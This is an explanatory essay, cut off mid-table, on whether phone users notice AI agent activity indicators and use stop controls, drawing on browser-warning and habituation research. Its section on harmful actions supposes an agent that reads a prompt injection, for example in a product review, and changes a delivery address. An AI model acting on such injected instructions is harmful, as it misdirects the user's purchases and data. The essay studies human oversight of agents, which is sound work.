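# Do Phone Users Heed AI Agent Indicators and Stop Buttons? Evidence from Research on Warnings and Consent

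## What an activity indicator and a stop button require of a phone user

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a phone by reading the screen and tapping, typing and scrolling in apps. It acts through the owner's accounts and makes mistakes, so phone makers usually pair it with two safeguards. An activity indicator is a passive sign, such as a dot, a glow or a notification, that the agent is running. A stop control is a button or gesture that halts it. The indicator helps only if the user notices it and follows up, and the stop control helps only if the user uses it. Whether users do these things can be tested, and psychologists and security researchers have spent decades studying similar behavior, such as how people respond to browser warnings and permission requests.

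An ordinary session starts with a request, such as for the usual groceries. The agent may ask a question or two, then opens the shopping app, searches for milk, taps to add it and scrolls to the next item. The indicator stays on screen throughout, and the stop control is a tap or two away. In the Gemini app, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the agent works in a virtual phone on the device while a live notification offers "View progress" and "Stop task". In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had the agent compare Uber fares and repeat a coffee order, and watched it in a small window. Singh found that it left the final payment to the user.

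### Two jobs for one sign

An activity indicator can alert users to activity they did not expect, or remind users who started an agent to check what it is doing. The same chip at the top of the screen may serve both purposes, but success means something different for each.

Phones already have indicators that reveal activity the user may not know about. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, Android shows an icon in the status bar while an app is using the microphone, camera or location, and tapping the icon shows which apps are responsible. Users who haven't started anything don't expect an icon, so seeing one tells them something new. The indicator can do little more than get them to notice it and understand what it means.

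By contrast, a user who has just asked an agent to order groceries cannot tell from the indicator whether the order is going wrong. The indicator is certain to be on whether the agent is ordering the right items or the wrong ones, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it does not change the user's estimate of the chance of an error. The user has to look at the agent's actions to find one. A reminder to check therefore helps only if the user does check and finds the error. Every user in a study could see the indicator without any harmful action becoming less likely to go through.

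Phone agents mostly need the kind of indicator that reminds. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes a notification chip that the user cannot dismiss, "so it's always clear when it's running", and adds that Gemini starts to automate a task only on the user's command. If that holds, unexpected sessions should be rare. They might be ones that the user has forgotten or that somebody else started on the same phone. The agent could still take an unexpected action during a session the user expects, and the chip would not show this.

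### From a harmful action to a successful stop

Suppose that, while shopping, the agent reads content containing a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to misdirect it. According to Google, one possible result is a changed delivery address. Six things then have to go right for the indicator and stop button to help the user.

The user has to be looking at the phone and notice the indicator, which shares the top of the screen with the clock, the battery level and any notifications. The user then has to understand that an agent is acting at that moment and that tapping the indicator opens a view of its actions. In that view, the user has to judge the action wrong. This is difficult because an agent filling in the wrong address looks just like one filling in the right address unless the user reads the address. Finally, the user has to decide that the problem is worth interrupting the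 task for and press the stop button in time.

How quickly the user must press stop depends on the action. The user can correct a wrong quantity in a cart any time before checkout. But once the agent has sent a message to a driver, pressing stop even one second later can only prevent further actions, not recall the message.

The chance that all six steps succeed is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the steps before it succeeded. To illustrate with invented figures, if each chance were 90%, all six steps would succeed about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If the chances for looking and noticing dropped to 50% each and the other four stayed at 90%, the result would be about 16%. These figures are for a single pass. A user who glances at the phone several times during a long task gets several passes, at least for errors that can still be corrected.

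Looking is probably the step users are most likely to skip, partly because of what the product is for. Google tells users that monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk" while Gemini uses screen automation, but its announcement of the feature also promised that Gemini would work in the background, "leaving you free to keep using your phone". Users who accept that offer are busy with something else. Singh did watch, but attributed this to the feature's novelty, so that experience doesn't show whether people would still watch after dozens of grocery orders.

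This stepwise account comes from research on warning labels and safety signs. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, in the 1990s. In the 1999 version, which Wogalter (2002) reproduces, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver must attend to the message, understand it, hold attitudes and beliefs that favour acting on it, and be motivated to act before any behaviour follows. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, divide attention into a switch (the person notices the warning) and maintenance (the person keeps attending long enough to take it in). Processing continues from one stage to the next unless something blocks it, so when a warning fails, an investigator can use the model to look for the stage where that happened.

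Lorrie Faith Cranor, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adapted the model to computers in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008). She added a component for capabilities, because systems sometimes require people to do things they cannot, and one for interference, because an attacker may hide or fake the message. She also cautioned that people skip or repeat steps in the sequence.

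Cranor distinguishes a warning, which alerts the user to act at once to avoid a hazard, from a status indicator, which reports the system's state. A phone agent's activity indicator is a status indicator. When a browser warns of a fraudulent site, software has already detected the hazard and the user only has to believe the warning. An activity indicator appears even though no hazard has been detected, so the user has to judge whether there is one. C-HIP has no separate stage for that judgment because it has already been made by the time a warning appears.

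The other distinction is a scale from passive to active. A passive indicator changes an icon or a colour and leaves the user's task alone. Sounds and animations lie further along. An interruptive warning, at the active end, blocks the task until the user responds. Cranor gives the example of Internet Explorer, which had two warnings for suspected fraudulent sites, one passive and one that appeared in place of the page. In the user study she draws on, Egelman, Cranor and Hong found that people noticed the blocking warning, but many missed the passive one, which usually appeared a few seconds after the page. Anyone who had begun typing into a form by then could dismiss it without seeing it.

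An approval prompt, which pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses an action, also belongs at the active end. The request is hard to miss, and the user doesn't have to rush to stop the agent in time. But the user still has to understand the request, judge it and decide, and must now do so every time the agent asks.

Recent work on AI oversight is a better guide to the judging that C-HIP leaves out. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The cues must be available, the person must detect and interpret them correctly, and an intervention must still be feasible. Their framework is for high-risk settings such as radiology, where organisations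 assign and train overseers. But it allows one person to be both user and overseer, as a phone owner is, although phone owners lack that training and usually haven't thought of overseeing as a role.

### Four ways of not responding

Sometimes nobody presses stop because people have got used to the indicator, but there are three other possible explanations.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, stress that it is involuntary and happens without awareness, so asking people whether they have habituated reveals little. The response typically falls steeply over the first few repetitions and then levels off. It falls faster when the stimulus is weak and frequent, so users may soon stop noticing a small dot that appears several times a day.

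Vance and colleagues found that after a rest, attention to security warnings had partly recovered by the next day. Recovery need not be complete. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* sets out to explain the standard features of habituation, which include declines in response that last for days or weeks.

Habituation also spreads to stimuli that resemble the familiar one, which researchers call generalization. In the model in *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024), the less a new stimulus resembles the familiar one, the more of the response returns. Users may therefore partly ignore an agent's chip from the first time they see it if it looks like other notifications.

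Consent fatigue is agreeing without consideration after many requests for agreement. It can look like habituation, but the user may see each request clearly. Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, a learned act that has become automatic because it reliably gets the person something. They place the two at opposite ends of C-HIP, habituation at attention and habit at behaviour. Tapping "Allow" gets the groceries ordered, so consent fatigue is closer to habit. Habituation and habit can reinforce each other, since a prompt the user has stopped reading is easy to approve by reflex.

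A person absorbed in another task may also fail to see something in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it can happen even the first time an indicator appears. The typist who dismissed the Internet Explorer warning without seeing it is a fair example.

Finally, people may see the sign, understand it and decide to ignore it. Cranor lists considerations that affect this decision, including past false alarms, the delay to the task and doubt that the risk is serious. The reasoning can be poor, as when one participant in the browser study took the option to continue as evidence that the site "couldn't be that bad". But a user who knows that the agent will stop at the checkout page, and who plans to read that page, has a fairly good reason not to watch the agent choose groceries.

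The explanations call for different remedies. A polymorphic warning, one whose appearance changes each time it is shown, addresses habituation but does little for someone who has weighed the risk and decided to continue. Fewer requests should ease consent fatigue. A sound or an interruption may reach someone whose attention is elsewhere. Designers cannot choose among these remedies based only on how many people pressed stop. Researchers also need to compare first exposures with later ones, track where people look, or ask them afterwards what they saw and why they carried on.

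### Four measures

Studies in this field report percentages that sound alike and measure different things.

- The click-through rate is the share of warnings shown that users dismiss in order to continue.
- The noticing rate is the share of people who report or show that they saw an indicator.
- The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a person refuses or stops.
- The base rate is the share of all warnings, prompts or agent actions in which something is really wrong.

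In a hypothetical example, 200 people each run one session with a phone agent. An activity indicator is on throughout, and 150 of them can say afterwards that they saw it, so the noticing rate is 75%. The phone also interrupts each session with a warning before each of five actions, for 1,000 warnings in all. Ten of the 1,000 actions are harmful, a base rate of 1%. The table shows four ways these 200 people might respond.

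| Response to the 1,000 warnings | Refusals | Click-through rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue every time | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuse only the 10 harmful actions | 10 | 99% | 100% |
| Refuse 40 harmless actions | 40 | 96% | 0% |
| Refuse the 10 harmful actions and 30 harmless ones | 40 | 96% | 100% |

The click-through rates of perfect users and users who click through everything differ by one percentage point. At a click-through rate of 96%, the catch rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The noticing rate is 75% in every row of the table.

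Let *b* be the base rate of harmful actions, *c* the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that users refuse) and *f* the share of harmless actions that users refuse. Then the click-through rate is 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*. When *b* is small, *bc* is close to zero, so the click-through rate depends mostly on *f*. Approval rates for agent actions are a poor measure of *c* for the same reason. To measure *c*, researchers have to know which actions were harmful, which usually means planting them.

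## How many people click through browser warnings

In laboratory studies in the 2000s, many people ignored browser warnings. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues showed warnings to 100 people who were looking up information online. Depending on the browser, 55% to 90% clicked through on their bank's site, and 60% to 100% did so on a university library's. In a 2008 study by Egelman, Cranor and Hong, a phishing attack fooled 90% of the people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its blocking warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's blocking warning. The laboratory setting may encourage people to click through. When another team repeated the 2009 study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

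### 25 million real decisions

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to browser warnings on their own computers. They used telemetry, the usage statistics that Firefox and Chrome collect from users who agree to share them. The data covered 25,405,944 warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, and showed whether the user clicked through or left.

All of these warnings interrupted users by filling the page, but users could bypass them. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that trick people into giving up passwords or other details. Both browsers used the same Google list of dangerous sites, which was very rarely wrong. A certificate warning, which the researchers call an SSL warning, appears when the browser cannot confirm that it has reached the genuine site. This can happen because someone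 is intercepting the connection or because a server is badly configured, and the browser usually can't distinguish between the two.

| Warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Chrome's certificate warning was the only one of the six that most users clicked through. They did so slightly less often on Android phones (64.6%) than on Windows (71.1%). The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable in the table because it is based on only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people running pre-release versions, while Chrome's is based on 16.7 million.

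Telemetry records what users clicked and when, but not what they read or thought. Someone who clicks through may have ignored the text or may know that the site is harmless, and someone who leaves may have understood the danger or just pressed the obvious button. Akhawe and Felt also could not tell which certificate warnings were false, so they could measure how often users clicked through warnings overall, but not how often users heeded warnings about real attacks.

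They did find indirect signs that some people pay attention. Chrome's warning included a short explanation of the specific error, and users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. The difference might arise only because the two errors occur on different kinds of site. To check, the researchers looked at Firefox, which showed the type of error only in a dialog after the main warning. There, the type made little difference to how many people went on. But everyone who reached the dialog had already clicked twice to get past the warning, which weakens the comparison.

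Response times, however, suggest that many users gave the warnings little thought. Of the users who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds. Users also clicked fastest on the most common error, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as warning fatigue. But a person who visits the same misconfigured site every morning would also click quickly, and with good reason. Users pressed "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

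### Why Chrome's rate was twice Firefox's

The click-through rates for the two certificate warnings differed by 37 percentage points, even though both warnings concerned the same kind of problem. The number of clicks needed to bypass a warning does not seem to fully explain why Chrome's rate was higher. Bypassing the certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but Chrome also had higher rates for malware and phishing warnings, which took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

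Part of the 37-point gap between Chrome and Firefox may come from which warnings the researchers counted. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Warnings that users could not bypass made up 20% of Chrome's total and 1% of Firefox's, and the researchers excluded them from the click-through rates. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this would explain up to 15 points of the gap if users would have heeded every excluded warning.

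In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of design by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. They randomly assigned Chrome users to the usual warning or one of six experimental ones, and recorded 130,754 warning views over ten days in August 2013. Users clicked through 67.9% of the usual warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies. Everyone in the experiment used Chrome, so the type of person who chooses Firefox can't explain this 12-point difference. The copy lacked Firefox's final pop-up, which turned back about 15% of the people who reached it. Adding the pop-up would lower the click-through rate by roughly another 8 points, so design explains between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers.

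It is less clear which part of the design mattered. Firefox's warning included a human figure, and the researchers suspected that feeling watched might make people more careful, but removing the figure changed the click-through rate by just 0.2 percentage points. Adding an image of a policeman to Chrome's own warning did not help, and adding one of a criminal lowered the rate by only 1.4 points. Giving the Firefox copy Google's colours and buttons made no difference. Requiring a second click deterred almost nobody, since 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. The remaining possible explanations were the wording, the layout and the choice of default button.

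By default, Firefox also permanently stored a user's decision to trust a faulty certificate, while Chrome kept the decision only until the browser restarted. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one site with a faulty certificate but visits another nine times. If the browser stores the decision, the user sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. If the browser warns on every visit, the user sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

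In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt (2016) used 1.6 million certificate warnings to test how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to click through a warning. Adherence, the share of warnings that users did not click through, was 56% when Chrome remembered the decision until the browser restarted, 70% when it remembered for a week and 75% for three months. Chrome adopted the one-week policy in September 2015, and adherence across 9.3 million later warnings was 72%.

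When a browser remembers users' decisions to click through warnings for longer, the share of warnings heeded can rise without anyone becoming more careful. Under the old policy, users heeded 56 out of 100 warnings and clicked through 44. If remembering decisions for a week removed 20 of those 44 and changed nothing else, users would heed 56 out of 80, or 70%. Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer needless warnings will make people take the remaining ones more seriously, but that effect isn't needed to explain their numbers. The three-month policy, the longest, also seems to have kept more mistaken decisions in effect. When a stored decision expired and the warning came back, people who had overridden it before now heeded it 26% of the time under that policy, compared with 16% under the old one.

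### Heeding a warning without understanding it

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tried to design a certificate warning that people would understand, but they succeeded mainly in getting people to obey it. They replaced the technical wording with short, plain text under the title "Your connection is not private". They also used what they call opinionated design, which promotes one choice through visual cues. The button for going back to safety was bright blue, while the link for proceeding was plain grey text that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced".

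Redesigning Chrome's certificate warning greatly increased adherence. In a randomized field experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome, users heeded 30.9% of the old warnings. The new text raised this to 32.1% in the old layout and 58.3% in the new layout, so the layout accounted for nearly all of the increase. After Google released the new warning in August 2014, adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Novelty is therefore an unlikely explanation, although most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month and so had few chances to get used to the new design.

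Chrome's new warning text barely improved comprehension. The researchers collected 7,537 survey responses to the texts of different warnings, all shown in the same neutral layout. One question asked whether ignoring the error while checking email might let a hacker read the email or give the respondent malware. The first answer was correct. With Chrome's old text, 37.7% got it right, and with the new text 49.2% did, about as many as would by guessing. Another question asked which information a hacker might see. Most respondents chose "All of the above" whichever text they had read, greatly overestimating the risk.

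The survey did not test the layout, and its respondents were not in the field experiment, so we can't tell from it whether the people who understood the warning were the ones who heeded it. But the new text improved understanding of the threat by 11 points and adherence by about one point. The people who left after the redesign had mostly followed a clear recommendation, which protects them only if the recommendation is right.

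Felt and colleagues could not separate real attacks from false alarms, so we don't know how often the warning was right. If one certificate warning in 1,000 signals a real attack, people avoiding attacks could account for at most 0.1 points of the 25-point rise, and people leaving harmless pages would account for the rest. Chrome's designers accepted that more people would leave harmless pages, partly to err on the side of caution and partly because they hoped that losing visitors would push site owners to fix their certificates.

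Mozilla later redesigned Firefox's error pages, partly to get more people to heed the warnings. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) reports success in three studies, including a usability test with eight people and a paid survey that compared the new pages with the old ones and with Chrome's. In neither of those two studies were people deciding whether to continue to a real site they wanted to reach, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour than Chrome's field counts.

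### Trusting the site over the warning

Malware warnings are almost always correct, so clicking through one is nearly always a mistake. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) investigated why people do it. The researchers had Chrome check whether each blocked site was already in the user's browsing history, and analysed 3,875,758 malware warnings from four weeks in early 2014. Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new ones.

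The daily click-through rate ranged from 9% to 17% for new sites and from 16% to 54% for familiar ones. The researchers found no correlation between the overall rate and the share of blocked sites that were familiar, although they had expected the rate to rise with that share. Something else was affecting how people judged sites they knew, possibly news coverage. In February 2013, a compromised advertising network set off warnings on YouTube and ABC News. News outlets advised readers to heed them, and Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings fell from 15% to 8%.

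A survey of 1,386 people helped to explain the difference. Respondents imagined meeting the warning on the way to YouTube and to an obscure blog. In the simplest version, 37% said they would continue to YouTube and 3% to the blog. "I'd assume that the malware block is in error," one wrote about YouTube. Because the choices were hypothetical, the gap between the two sites is more informative than either figure. The respondents had a sensible reason to trust YouTube more, since well-known sites are safer on average. But attackers can compromise those sites too, and by the time the warning appears, Google has detected a problem on that particular site. The respondents judged the site by its reputation and gave too little weight to this new evidence.

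### Is it reasonable to ignore warnings?

Clicking through a warning may be a reasonable choice rather than carelessness. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject security advice are making a sound economic decision, because following the advice takes everyone effort every day, while the attack it prevents harms only a few. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevented it completely would be worth following only if it took each user less than one second a day.

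Herley considers certificate warnings an extreme case. Phishing sites in 2009 almost never used certificates, because a site with a faulty certificate triggered a warning and a site with none did not. The warnings people saw came from legitimate sites with expired or mismatched certificates. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that, to a good approximation, all such warnings were false alarms. Users respond to the usual outcome, in which no harm occurs, rather than the worst case that experts warn about.

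The same reasoning applies to a single warning. Let *b* again be the base rate, *H* the harm from continuing into a real attack, and *L* the loss from leaving a harmless page. Heeding the warning is the better choice on average if *bH* > (1 − *b*)*L*. If one warning in 10,000 is real and leaving a harmless page wastes one minute, leaving is worthwhile only if an attack would lose the user more than about a week. With a malware warning, *b* is close to 1, so leaving is almost always the better choice.

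The 2013 counts fit this fairly well. In both browsers, users clicked through certificate warnings much more often than malware and phishing warnings. Later work also supports the premise that most certificate warnings are false alarms. Felt's slides, *Improving SSL warnings*, list causes such as a wrong clock on the user's device, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. But Herley's figure of 100% has not held up. Felt and colleagues cite reported attacks after 2009 on Facebook users in Syria and on Google and GitHub users in China, in which certificate warnings did appear. An average over all users is a poor guide for a dissident, for whom *H* could be prison.

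The effect of the redesign is harder to explain with Herley's account. Adherence rose by 27 points in the experiment, although moving a button did not change how many warnings were real or how much harm an attack would do. Proceeding took slightly more work, but the 2014 experiment suggests that one extra click deters hardly anyone. Some users may have taken the stronger recommendation as evidence of greater danger. Even so, people whose decisions shift this much with the layout are unlikely to have weighed the pros and cons carefully beforehand.

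Herley also claims that users understand the risks better than the experts do. That may be true of certificate warnings, but it is harder to defend for malware warnings. People who clicked through to a familiar site that was spreading malware made a sensible choice given their beliefs, but they had badly underestimated *b*.

In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning why they reacted as they did. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the situation. The researchers found no dominant failure, such as habituation, that would explain why people ignore modern warnings, so they recommend fixing a range of smaller misunderstandings.

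This is good evidence that many people who continue past a warning have a reason in mind. It is weaker evidence against habituation, because people can't reliably report it. Researchers have therefore used brain imaging to study habituation more directly.

### What carries over to a phone agent

An approval prompt blocks the agent's task much as these warnings block a page, so users will usually see it. How they respond probably depends on how often something is wrong. A prompt that appeared only when software detected a likely attack would resemble a malware warning, which most users heeded. A prompt before every message or purchase would mostly concern harmless actions, so it would be more like a certificate warning. Chrome users clicked through 70% of those in 2013.

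The percentages for browser warnings should not be applied to AI agents' requests. Refusing an agent's request holds up a task the user asked for, while someone who leaves a web page may miss an article. An agent may also ask several times during one task, whereas most people saw a certificate warning once a month or less. Experiments in which people approve an agent's actions are a better source of numbers.

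Designers could copy Chrome's layout and make refusal the prominent choice. This would probably stop more harmful actions, but if harmful actions are rare, most of the extra refusals would block things the user wanted done. Users could also turn the prompts off or switch to an agent that asks for approval less often. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that Chrome lets people bypass malware warnings partly because a determined user might otherwise turn off the protection or open the site in another browser.

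With an "always allow" option, as with Chrome's longer memory, one mistaken approval stays in force. The option also removes routine prompts, so the refusal rate would rise even if users read the remaining prompts no more carefully. Users may also think a request is safe because it involves a shop they use every week, even when the agent has just read a malicious instruction in one of that shop's product reviews.

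None of the click-through rates applies to an activity indicator, because it gives the user nothing to click through. These studies count only what people do after a warning has stopped them, so they don't measure whether people notice a sign at all. The browser's closest equivalent to an agent's chip is the lock icon that marks a secure connection. Akhawe and Felt summarise an eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen in which none of 16 people looked at the lock while browsing normally. In another study, by Sobey and colleagues, none of 28 people clicked on the browser's sign that a site had passed a stricter identity check, and the sign did not affect their decisions. Both studies are small. Like an agent's chip, neither sign was meant to warn of danger.

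## What repetition does to attention, in the brain and over weeks of phone use

Researchers at Brigham Young University measured habituation without relying on self-reports. They scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings, tracked people's eye and mouse movements, and then recorded what people did on their own phones for three weeks.

### What a brain scan can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which change with the activity of nearby nerve cells. It estimates how strongly each cube of brain tissue, about three millimetres wide, responds to a picture. When a person sees the same picture again, the areas that process vision usually respond less. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression and still debate its cause. It probably happens both because cells that have just responded are less able to respond again and because the brain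 predicts a familiar picture and so has less to process.

A weaker response could also mean the person is getting tired. To check, researchers mix in pictures that appear only once. A tired person would respond less to these too, so a drop that affects only the repeated pictures must come from the repetition.

Repetition suppression shows that the brain responds less to a warning it has seen before, but not that the person will ignore the warning. Someone who recognises a warning at a glance and always leaves the page would show the same drop and still be safe. Vance and colleagues raise this possibility about their own scans. Their participants looked at pictures of warnings for three seconds each, with no site to visit and nothing to lose.

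### The drop at the second showing

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and by smaller amounts after that. If attention declines the same way, most of the loss happens almost immediately, long before people would complain of seeing a warning too often.

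The same paper introduced the polymorphic warning as a remedy. It draws on a theory of habituation in which the brain stores a model of each stimulus and compares later stimuli with it. The response weakens when they match the model and recovers when they don't. A warning that keeps changing should match less well, even if its wording stays the same.

In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) designed 12 variations of a warning and used brain scans to pick the ones that held attention best. In the scanner experiment, with 25 people, brain regions related to attention habituated less to polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance, than to conventional ones. The four best variations added a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turned the background red, made the warning jiggle as it appeared, or made it zoom in. The researchers then tested these four on 80 people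 using their own computers. Mouse movements, used as a stand-in for attention, also showed less habituation.

In 2020 the group published a closer study of which parts of the brain change. Twenty-two people saw 20 warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software six times each. Activity fell in 13 regions, including much of the visual system, and the decline continued through the sixth showing. It rose in two regions of the default mode network, which tends to be more active when people's minds wander. That fits with growing inattention, although the scans can't show what anyone was thinking about.

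Warnings also triggered more activity in the anterior insula, a region linked to anticipating harm, than ordinary screenshots did. But this response weakened with repetition too, so people seem to habituate to alarming messages much as they do to dull ones.

### Five days of warnings

Each of those experiments lasted a single session, but phone owners sleep and then see the same notifications the next day. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people at the same time each day for five days and tracked their eyes during the scans. The 2018 paper by Vance and colleagues analyses the same 15 people in more detail, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

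Each day the participants saw 260 images and rated the severity of each image's content. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day in a fixed form, and another 20 appeared once a day in each of the four polymorphic variations. The remaining 100 images showed ordinary software. By the end of the week, each fixed warning had appeared 20 times.

The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. People made an average of 9.1 fixations per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of 19%. The time their eyes rested on each warning fell by 11%, from 2.35 seconds to 2.08. These are fairly modest changes, though the 2017 paper calls the overall drop in attention "dramatic". On the fifth day people still looked at each warning for about two of the three seconds it was on screen, perhaps because they had to rate it.

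People recovered roughly half of each day's lost attention overnight. They made 0.37 more fixations on a warning's first showing of the day than on its last showing the day before. In the researchers' model, each repetition within a day reduced fixations by about 0.25, so the three repeats after the first showing reduced them by about 0.76 in total. The recovery varied a great deal, with a standardised effect size of only 0.23, which is conventionally small.

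The scan results were similar. Responses recovered significantly by the second, third and fourth days in nearly every brain region tested, but not by the fifth. The eye data also suggest that recovery shrank over the week, though the scans show no clear trend.

Polymorphic warnings lost about 0.20 fixations per repetition, compared with 0.31 for fixed ones. Attention to them did not recover any better overnight. The team chose a sample of only 15 people because a pilot study had found a very large effect of repetition. That may be enough people to detect the effect of repetition but too few to detect a difference in recovery between the two designs.

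### Three weeks of installing apps

The second experiment in the 2018 paper is the closest of these studies to everyday use of a phone agent. It measured the decisions people made on their own phones, at times and places they chose.

Vance and colleagues built an Android app store but told the university students in their study that the research team had nothing to do with it. Every weekday for three weeks, the store offered ten little-known apps from a new category, such as travel or finance. The students had to install three and rank them. They thought the study was about how people rank apps.

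When participants tapped "Download", a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper, but four were not: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording audio at any time and selling browsing data. Participants were told never to install an app that requested any of these four, and that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. They all had to pass a quiz on the four permissions before starting.

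The analysis covers the 102 people who completed at least seven of the 15 days. They saw 7,248 warnings in total, or just under five per person per weekday, and 2,695 of these contained a risky permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 people and changed each time for the other 47.

Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the people with the fixed warning refused 55% and those with the polymorphic warning refused 76%. The researchers had planted the risky permissions, so these figures measure how often people caught them. Among people with the fixed warning, that rate fell by 32 percentage points in 15 working days, at about five warnings a day.

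In the researchers' model, each additional fixed warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by only about 2.7%. But the average participant saw around 71 warnings, and over that many the odds fell from about 8 to 1 to little better than even. Each additional polymorphic warning lowered the odds by about 1.2%.

Breaks helped here too. The odds of refusing were about twice as high when a risky warning came after a day or more without warnings. The evidence is weak, since the result only just passes a one-sided statistical test.

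### Was it habituation?

The students may have had other reasons for accepting risky apps more often over the weeks. Nothing bad ever happened to those who did, so they could have learned not to believe the warnings. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect. The students may also have tired of the task, because anyone who refused an app had to find another to reach the day's three.

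Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the polymorphic group kept refusing most risky apps. This is a good argument that appearance matters. Both groups also started at 87%, so the changing warnings did not look more serious from the first day. The 21-point gap at the end is therefore reasonable evidence of habituation, or at least of something that changing the warning's appearance can prevent. The polymorphic group's 11-point drop could have any of these causes.

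The analysis covers only the risky warnings, so it can't distinguish students who had stopped reading from students who had become readier to tap "Accept" on everything. Comparing refusals of safe apps would help to tell them apart.

The 55% figure is a poor guide to how often phone owners would catch a harmful request. Unlike owners, the students had a list of exactly what to refuse. They also met risky warnings often (37% of the total), while owners would rarely meet a harmful request from an agent. But the students were doing an assigned task with apps they hadn't chosen, and might have taken more care over their own affairs. The direction of the change and the difference between the two designs are more likely to hold elsewhere.

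### How long a changing warning would work

The polymorphic warning in the field experiment had 16 versions, half of them animated, including one that flipped as it appeared. Each participant saw four versions for four days, then moved on to another four. The 16 versions were just enough to last 15 days, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened once participants returned to earlier sets.

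The five-day experiment is somewhat reassuring because it reused the same four variations every day and they kept their advantage all week. Vance and colleagues conclude that a small set of designs is enough. But they based that conclusion on brain activity and eye movements, as they acknowledge, and a week is short for a feature that people may use for years.

The polymorphic warning slowed the decline but did not stop it. If its catch rate kept falling by 11 points every three weeks, it would reach 55% after about nine weeks instead of three. Habituation usually levels off, so the actual decline may be slower. The results support a delay of weeks or months, but nobody has shown that the benefit is permanent.

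Changing a warning's appearance can also make fakes harder to spot, a drawback these experiments did not measure. People recognise a genuine system warning partly by its familiar look, which is a less reliable guide if the real one can be red, jiggling or upside down. A phone maker could limit this problem by keeping constant one feature that apps cannot copy, such as a reserved area of the screen.

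### When ordinary notifications wear out a warning in advance

The students habituated to a warning they had seen dozens of times. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to a security warning people have never seen.

Researchers recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, with ten seconds for each. After every picture, a small notification showed the person's score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. For half of the participants, a security message replaced the score after the first picture, before they had seen any notifications. The other half got the message after the fifteenth picture, when they had dismissed 14 notifications. Participants believed they were loading real outside websites, and many thought the security message was real.

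There were four security messages, all modelled on Firefox. Two looked much like the score notification and two looked quite different. The percentages below are calculated from the odds the paper reports, and each is based on about 60 people.

| Security message | Resemblance to the score notification | Clicked through after 1 picture | Clicked through after 15 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site asks for the user's location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
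| A site asks to install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |

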